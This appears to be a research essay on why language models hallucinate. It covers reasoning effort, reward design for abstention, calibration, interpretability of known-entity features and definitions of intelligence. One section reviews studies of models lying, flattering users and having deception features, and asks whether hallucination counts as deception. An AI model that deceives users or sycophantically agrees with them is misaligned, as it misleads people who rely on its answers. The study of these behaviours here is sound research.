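A model can decline to answer a question and still say something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false or invented information about related subjects in 17% of them.

At medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less than at low effort, the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning caused hallucination. But the figures include only finished answers, and the model often ran out of space at medium effort, so the unfinished cases could have changed the result.

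### Longer reasoning in the same model

Training changes a model's parameters, while an effort setting changes only how much the finished model writes before it answers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the effort setting of 14 reasoning models on three tests of factual knowledge, without web search. For six models, they also compared answers given with reasoning to answers given with little or no reasoning. Their results on SimpleQA follow.

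| Model | Correct: without → with reasoning | Wrong: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% |

Some reasoning reduced wrong answers in four of the six models. But when reasoning effort went from low to high, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy.

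To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at one effort level but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were to questions it had left unanswered at low effort. On the other two tests, the figure was above 85%. Grok-3 mini changed in the opposite direction, giving 4.4 points fewer wrong answers at high effort, and 93.1% of the answers that were no longer wrong had become abstentions. In both cases, effort mainly changed how often the model answered. A simple identity shows why this matters so much:

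share of wrong answers = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

If a model attempts more questions and its attempts are no more reliable, it will answer a larger share of all questions wrongly. For example, gpt-oss-20b abstained at low effort when asked what year a researcher received an honour. At higher effort, it first suggested "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, including a reference to his CV, wrote that it was "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year.

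More computation cannot supply a fact that the model never stored. Zhao and colleagues prove this for arbitrary facts with m equally likely answers. If I is the information that the trained model contains about the true answer, then however long it reasons,

chance of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

For an unknown birthday, m is 365 and I is zero, so the lower bound on the failure rate is about 88%, somewhat below the true rate for a random guess. Abstentions count as failures here, so the theorem limits accuracy but does not predict more hallucination. In experiments, hallucination increased because the models more readily answered questions instead of abstaining.

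Extra effort helps when a model can find new information. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool for 200 difficult research questions, more effort raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Reasoning effort may hardly matter when the prompt contains all the necessary facts. In Liu and colleagues' grid games, GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every effort setting. Effort had uneven effects in *HALLUHARD*. Kirichenko and colleagues tested s1.1 on answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems, raising its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. The model became more accurate on the answerable problems, but it either got no better or got worse at declining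 to answer the unanswerable ones. The same experiment with o1 gave mixed results.

### Whether errors compound with length

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has given a more general reason to expect long answers to go wrong. Since 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he has argued that a model producing one token at a time risks leaving the range of correct answers at each step and has no way back. If the chance of an error at each step is e, and the errors are independent, then

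chance of a faultless answer of n steps = (1 − e)^n

| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |

If the error rate falls to a tenth, an answer can be only about ten times as long before its chance of success drops to the same level. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, so on these assumptions it should almost never reach a correct answer.

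Errors are not independent, however. Chakrabarti's results suggest that the 8B Qwen3 model has a 29% chance of making an unsupported claim after a supported one, and about a 50% chance after an unsupported one. At those rates, about 37% of all claims would be unsupported. If errors were independent, as the formula assumes, 1.0% of ten-claim answers would have no errors, but clustering raises the figure to 2.9%. The answers that do go wrong tend to contain several errors.

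The assumption that a model cannot recover from errors matters more. If it corrects a share c of its errors before giving the final answer, the chance of an error-free answer becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^n, where e is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps. With a 1% error rate and 1,000 steps, correcting 90% of errors raises that chance from 0.004% to 36.8%.

Reasoning models often benefit from writing more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can never undo an error. In one test, Zhao and colleagues asked questions that take several steps, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5 answered 14.6% of these correctly with minimal reasoning and 64.9% after an average of 675 reasoning tokens. Part of the gain came from attempting more questions, but the share of attempts it got right also rose, from about 58% to 81%.

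Correction is much harder when the model has nothing to check an answer against. It can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it can't confirm an obscure date by calculation. In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort, and then kept reappearing. Zhao and colleagues describe this as hallucinated answers appearing earlier, which is true only relative to the length of the reasoning. The reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the model had probably written more tokens before the wrong answer appeared. Most of the extra reasoning still came after that point.

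LeCun's argument therefore describes a real risk for long answers that a model cannot check. It does not show that more capable models make more errors, because a more capable model has a lower error rate per step or corrects more of its errors.

### Rewarding abstention

If the reward discourages abstention, changing it should bring abstention back. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with the same algorithm, GRPO, and two different rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. (GRPO compares rewards within a group, so this produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.) The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows averages over four tests of factual questions, which the models answered without access to documents.

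| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | abstention counts as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | only wrong answers lose a point | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | abstention counts as wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
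| Qwen2.5-7B | only wrong answers lose a point | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Treating abstention as wrong made both models more accurate but almost eliminated abstention, so their wrong answers increased too. OpenAI reported the same pattern for o3. With the other reward, wrong answers were more than 40 percentage points lower than with the first, but accuracy was also lower, by 5.7 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. When the models also received relevant documents, Llama no longer lost accuracy compared with no further training. Its correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

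The new reward can also make a model abstain too often. Early in training, groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions are common, and in those groups every abstention has a positive advantage. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model can then collapse into abstaining on almost everything. Once all its answers to a question are abstentions, they all receive the same reward, so the model can't learn from that question.

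*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward of one for a correct answer or an open admission of uncertainty, and zero for a wrong answer. A model could earn full marks by never answering, but Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. According to the paper, the easiest way for the model to earn more reward was to keep its confident correct answers and replace the doubtful ones with admissions of uncertainty.

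A developer can also choose an intermediate reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

Changing the training problems works too. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of them with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B then abstained on 81% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after the usual training. Its accuracy fell by two points on school mathematics and eight on a small set of competition problems. The 1.5B model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set.

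The training also carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the unanswerable questions, up from 1%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so they can't rule out that the model also began to abstain on factual questions it could have answered.

### Reasoning or the reward

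Wei and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that the reward is the main cause, because the two versions of each model differed only in the reward. The choice of reward changed Llama's share of wrong answers by 43 points. Reasoning itself had no consistent effect of that kind. It reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA in four of the six models that Zhao and colleagues tested with and without it.

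In several models, long reasoning turned abstentions into wrong answers, although we can't tell from the experiments whether earlier rewards caused this. Training by imitation can also reduce abstention without any reward, as it did in the distilled models.

The controlled experiments used models of at most 8B parameters. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for o3, so the explanation is plausible for that model but unproven. The small GPT-5 model, which also reasons before it answers, left more than half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered in OpenAI's test, so training for reasoning need not produce a model that always guesses.

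## Whether models know what they do not know

Training can teach a model to abstain, but the model will abstain on the right questions only if something in it distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. Saying that a model "knows" the difference can mean that it contains information about its own uncertainty, such as a low probability for the answer it is about to give. It can also mean that the model can report this uncertainty when asked, or that it acts on the uncertainty by declining to answer.

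A model can answer a question even when its probabilities indicate that it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the group, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model that had stored a date would have given the same one nearly every time, so DeepSeek-V3's probabilities must have been spread over many dates.

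An observer can infer a model's uncertainty from such behaviour, much as researchers infer a rat's confidence in a decision from how long it waits for a food reward. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) makes this comparison but treats explicit statements, such as "I'm 70% sure", as the true test of whether a model can assess its own confidence. Abstention matters at least as much to users, because few of them ask the same question three times or ask for a percentage.

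### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions and states 70% confidence in each answer, about 70 of the answers will be right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
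|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 25% | +25 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 49 | 98% | −8 points |

The model's average confidence is 76% and it is right 72% of the time, so it is overconfident by 4 points overall. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, ignoring their direction and weighting each gap by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8, or 12 points. It is larger than 4 because underconfidence on the easy questions does not cancel overconfidence on the hard ones.

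A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model answered 72% of questions correctly and stated 72% confidence every time, its calibration would be perfect, but its stated confidence would not help anyone identify the wrong answers. A model could also be well calibrated when asked for percentages and still present a 50% guess as fact in an ordinary reply.

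### Measurements since 2022

The first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), gave fairly encouraging results. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. Models judged an answer more accurately when they first saw several of their own attempts at the question.

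Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. These probabilities rose when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint, as they should. The ability to make these predictions partly carried over to new kinds of tasks, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that post-training can damage calibration. If human raters prefer confident replies, for example, a model may learn to sound more confident than it should.

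In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 under a preregistered plan. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, because their confidence also changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder.

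In LifeEval, one of the six sets, the difficulty can be measured exactly. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability. On average, models gave a probability of 34.2% for the one-year range, when the actual figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, when the actual figure was 92.0%.

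| LifeEval average | Five reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation of stated confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Both groups guessed about equally well, so nearly all of the difference is in how well they judged their guesses. Reasoning may not be the cause, since several of the other models were also smaller or older. The life tables may also have been in the training text, which would make guesses on this subject unusually easy to judge.

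A model that states its confidence accurately on one task can still fail to abstain on another when it is likely to be wrong. On LifeEval, o3's average stated confidence was 54.1% and its actual chance of being right was 54.2%. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's published shares of right and wrong answers for o3 add up to 100%, so it hardly ever abstained, although about half of its answers were wrong. The two tests cover different subjects, and o3 may judge its memory for obscure facts less well than its estimates of lifespans.

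The confidence models state also depends on how testers ask for it. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models were less overconfident when asked for their confidence and their answer in separate prompts. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that how confident a model sounds in ordinary replies is a poor match for its internal uncertainty, and that a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly.

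Looking back on a task seems to help people judge their performance more than it helps models. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes experiments in which Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and their colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after tasks such as predicting Academy Award winners. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. In Cash's example, people who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 once they had finished.

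*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) compared how confident people and chatbots were in their predictions of American football games with how accurate those predictions were. ChatGPT was well calibrated overall, while people were slightly underconfident and Google's Bard was marginally overconfident. But neither the people nor the chatbots were good at telling which of their predictions would turn out right.

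### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Research on models' internal activity suggests where some of their information about uncertainty comes from. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They can then strengthen or weaken the feature, which is called steering, and see whether the model's output changes.

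In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated a known-entity feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-entity feature.

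These features affected whether the models declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues gave the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

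The autoencoder had learned these features from the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to decline to answer. The model therefore seems to learn which names are familiar during pretraining, and to learn during post-training to use that information when deciding whether to answer.

Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, started with an invented name, Michael Batkin. When the model merely continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant the same thing, it apologised and said that it had no record of him. The steps appear to be as follows:

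1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, whatever the question.
2. An unfamiliar name activates other features that strengthen them.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, the model gives an answer.

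Steering mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Without any such intervention, the model had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

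This is good evidence that familiarity can cause a hallucination, but it explains only part of the process. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

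The mechanism may be harder to control in larger models. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* studied Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model, and found a feature that scored a known entity above an unknown one about 81% of the time. However, steering that feature alone did not make the model better at choosing which questions to decline.

### False answers when the model has the right one

Missing knowledge does not explain every hallucination. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then added text before them. The model then got some of the questions wrong. In one version, the added text was a childlike request for help with a big school project.

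Many of these wrong answers were also confident, as measured by the probability of the first token or by how little the meaning varied between repeated answers. Simhi and colleagues set the confidence threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, and 10% to 40% of the hallucinations were above it. In one comparison, about a fifth of the pretrained Mistral model's hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's had a probability of at least 0.9. A model that abstained whenever its probability was low would still make these errors.

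The same questions tended to cause errors under different prompts, so the errors were not just noise. But one prompt asked the model to answer as Bob, the less clever of two students, who only needed to pass and was better off guessing than leaving a blank. A wrong answer may be a reasonable prediction of what Bob would write. The childlike prompt had less of this problem and still produced confident errors.

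Rephrasing a question can show whether a model has the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the tester rewords the question from errors that persist however the tester words it. If an error disappears, the model must already have had access to the right answer, because the rewording added no new information.

Steering experiments support the same distinction. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of three models with 7B to 9B parameters to make them more accurate. This removed up to 22% of the hallucinations on questions the models could otherwise answer, but less than 8% on questions where they seemed to lack the answer. A method that reduces one kind of error may therefore do little to reduce the other.

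### Whether a hallucinating model is deceiving

Researchers have found features that represent deception and change a model's output when strengthened, but this does not show that such features cause ordinary hallucinations. One might suspect that they are active when a model hallucinates, since a model that can give a false answer while holding the right one may seem to be lying. Lindsey and colleagues explain the Karpathy error by features for familiar names and known answers, and mention no deception features.

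*Representations in Motion* (2026) tracked models' internal activity from layer to layer while they lied, agreed with users to please them, reasoned about space or hallucinated. In the first three cases, the activity lined up with a direction related to the task and then turned steadily towards the final answer. Hallucination showed no such stable pattern. The paper suggests that lying transforms something the model represents well, while hallucination reflects unstable or incomplete representations. Spatial reasoning shows the same pattern as lying, so the pattern alone cannot identify deception.

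The labels can also mislead. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) says that most earlier work conflates hallucination with intentional deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes detectors that confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar internal activity. A feature that researchers label "deception" may therefore respond to falsehood, to negation or to the topic of lying. *HACK* uses "dishonest" for errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge, meaning only that the answer does not match what the model has stored.

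To establish the claim, researchers would have to measure the same features in one model during honest answers, instructed lies and natural hallucinations, and show that weakening the features reduces the hallucinations. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect this.

### Partial knowledge

In OpenAI's Māori example, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline to answer, while one that knows some has to judge its confidence. This fits the known-name mechanism well. Suppose a model answers whenever the names in a question are familiar and abstains otherwise. If lucky guesses are rare, the number of wrong answers is about the number of questions with familiar names minus the number it can answer correctly. The table shows what could happen with 100 questions on one subject.

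| Knowledge of the subject | Familiar names | Answers stored | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A little | 40 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Moderate | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| A lot | 95 | 85 | 10 | 5 |

In this example, wrong answers are most common when a model has learned a moderate amount about the subject. As it learned more, it would hallucinate more at first and then less, because names become familiar sooner than the facts about them.

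The evidence for such a peak is limited. The Karpathy error is a single case. Ferrando and colleagues left out entities about which a model got only one fact right, so their experiments did not cover the middle range. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain more on invented items than on real but obscure ones, which is consistent with a peak, but they did not measure how familiar each item was.

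LifeEval gives some reason to doubt that questions of middling difficulty are the most dangerous, since its models were most overconfident on the hardest questions. But those models had to guess every time. If a model abstains on the questions it finds least familiar, it gives no answer where its judgement is worst. Whether the middle range is the most dangerous therefore depends on how reliably models abstain on unfamiliar questions.

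Small models often lack that reliability. The smallest models in the programming study almost never refused an impossible request. In Michael and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that was not underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. OpenAI says only that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. Its example refutes the idea that avoiding hallucination requires a large model, but it does not show that small models usually know their limits better. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at judging their own answers.

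A small chatbot is also rarely as ignorant of a subject as the model that knows no Māori. It has learned from text on nearly every subject, so it has partial knowledge of many. A larger model knows some of these subjects well, but it also knows a little about people, papers and places that the small model would not recognise.

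## What intelligence means: the main definitions, and what each implies for hallucination

The necessity claim is that intelligence itself brings hallucination with it, so testing it requires a definition of intelligence. Experts have never agreed on one. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different definitions in a 1986 survey.

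Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a computer. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gives an example in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). Children who can repeat back a long string of digits tend to do well on other intellectual tasks too, but even a very limited computer can repeat the digits.

### Reaching goals

McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people get what they want. He thought intelligence came in degrees and involved many mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood. The chess programs of his time played at grandmaster level by using enormous amounts of computation in place of most of the mechanisms a human player uses.

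Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 existing definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned it into a formula. An agent acts in an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one of their examples, the agent is a player who guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the result, and keeps the coins if the guess was right.

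Legg and Hutter accept that a system with no goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense. But nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would have no practical consequences. Their measure of intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
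- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

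The agent's intelligence is Υ(π). Two invented environments show how the formula treats false answers. Both are quizzes of 100 questions worth 0.01 points each. One gives credit only for right answers, while the other also gives half credit for "I don't know". Suppose their shortest programs are 4 and 5 bits long, giving them weights of 1/16 and 1/32. (Real quizzes would need far longer programs, because they have to contain the answers.) Three agents can each answer 60 of the questions correctly without guessing, and would get 4 of the other 40 right by guessing.

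| Agent | Credit for right answers only | Half credit for "I don't know" | Weighted sum | Wrong answers in both quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.0600 | 72 |
| Never guesses | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Guesses only where it pays | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.0650 | 36 |

On these two environments, the most intelligent agent is the one that adapts its guessing to the scoring. It gives more wrong answers than the agent that never guesses and fewer than the one that always does, so the number of false answers neither rises nor falls steadily with intelligence. (The calculation ignores the questions that the agent would need to work out the scoring rule.)

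An agent that is very good at only one thing also scores low under the formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn a high reward in chess, but it could do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it is a complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

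Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test, and a test could only sample the environments.

The weights are more open to objection. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Changing the weights can change how agents rank. If the shortest program for the quiz with half credit were 7 bits long, the agent that always guesses would score 0.0450 and overtake the agent that never guesses, which would score 0.0438.

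### Predicting, steering and understanding

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against building AI smarter than people, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into the ability to predict the world and the ability to steer it towards a chosen outcome. An intelligence is more general if it can do both in more domains. They wrote that OpenAI's o1 had more knowledge than any single person but was still in some sense "shallow" compared with a twelve-year-old.

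We can check a prediction against what happens, but we can only judge steering if we know the intended destination. In their example, a driver who ends up at a supermarket has steered successfully if they wanted groceries, but not if they were trying to reach an emergency room. Similarly, a chatbot's false sentence might be a failure of steering or a success, depending on the outcome the system was steering towards.

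*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes building a system with only the predictive half, a "Scientist AI" trained to understand its data as well as possible but not to pursue goals. Researchers could use its probabilities to design experiments or to check the behaviour of other AI systems. The paper is mainly about safety, not the meaning of "intelligence". But if such a system could make important contributions to science, it would be odd to deny that it was intelligent, and so goals would not be essential to intelligence.

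A Scientist AI could also easily avoid hallucination. When asked for a stranger's birthday, it could give every date a probability of about 1 in 365, which would accurately reflect what it knows. A chatbot that states one date as fact is almost certainly wrong.

### Learning new skills

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task, so a high level of skill is weak evidence that the system can handle something new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it practised. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that neither could prepare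 for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this to schools, where people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for being a "walking encyclopedia". By that standard, knowing a huge number of facts is not itself evidence that a chatbot is intelligent.

It is unclear whether a finished chatbot is the right thing to measure. In Chollet's scheme, an intelligent system produces "skill programs", which then perform the task. When developers train a neural network to play a game, he counts the training procedure as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would be more like a product of intelligence. But a chatbot can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which looks like acquiring a skill.

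Under Chollet's definition, hallucination depends on what a system has learned. A system that learns quickly but was trained on little text will lack many facts, and it may or may not have learned to abstain when it lacks the answer. Abstaining is itself a skill, and systems can differ in how efficiently they acquire it. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, for example, the 7B model needed fewer unanswerable training problems than the 1.5B model to learn to abstain. This is roughly the comparison Chollet has in mind, although a fair one would need two models with the same initial knowledge.

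*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet's own tests, the ARC benchmarks, use abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that a high score may reflect an aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet says that his definition is meant to be useful for research and that other definitions may also be valid.

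### Matching a well-educated adult

Many researchers describe their aim as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that can match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. A system that scores 100% would be an AGI.

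| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

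This is the only one of these definitions that mentions hallucination. Six of its ten points for memory retrieval are for producing ideas and words quickly, and the other four are for not making things up. One sample question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. To earn the four points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA without web search. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of the four. In Zhao and colleagues' later test, GPT-5 with reasoning still answered 14.9% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly.

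If the test measures the hallucination rate as a share of all questions, a system that always replied "I don't know" would meet the limit. A grader could still refuse to award the points, because Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient. The test apparently gives no partial credit, so a model that cut its rate from 50% to 6% would gain no points.

They switch off web search because they regard it as a workaround that hides a weak memory. Whether the model remembered a date or looked it up matters for a definition based on human abilities, because such a definition concerns what the system can do by itself. It makes little difference to a user who just needs the correct date.

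Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement on single benchmarks but objects to the equal weights. A system that did very well on speed would earn about nine points even if it could retain nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. The same advice applies to hallucination, because a system could reach 96% without earning any of the four points for avoiding it.

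### Where the definitions agree and differ

Most of these definitions combine an understanding of the world with an ability to act in it. Yudkowsky and Soares name both parts explicitly. Legg and Hutter score only the rewards an agent earns, but an agent that could not predict the results of its actions would earn few. The table shows the main differences.

| Definition | What counts | Are goals essential? | Is the human mind the measure? |
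|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | Achieving goals | Yes | Not in principle |
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across environments | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Predicting and steering | Yes, for steering | No |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Understanding data | No | Not specified |
| Chollet | Efficient learning | Tasks have scores, but the system need not choose its own goals | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Performance on human abilities | Hardly, since planning towards a goal is worth 1% | Yes |

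Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the human mind partly for practical reasons. He argues that intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and that researchers can meaningfully assess only the range people care about. He therefore rejects their single scale for all possible agents. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would also apply to systems with quite different senses and surroundings, and they were unsure how well a person would score on it, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

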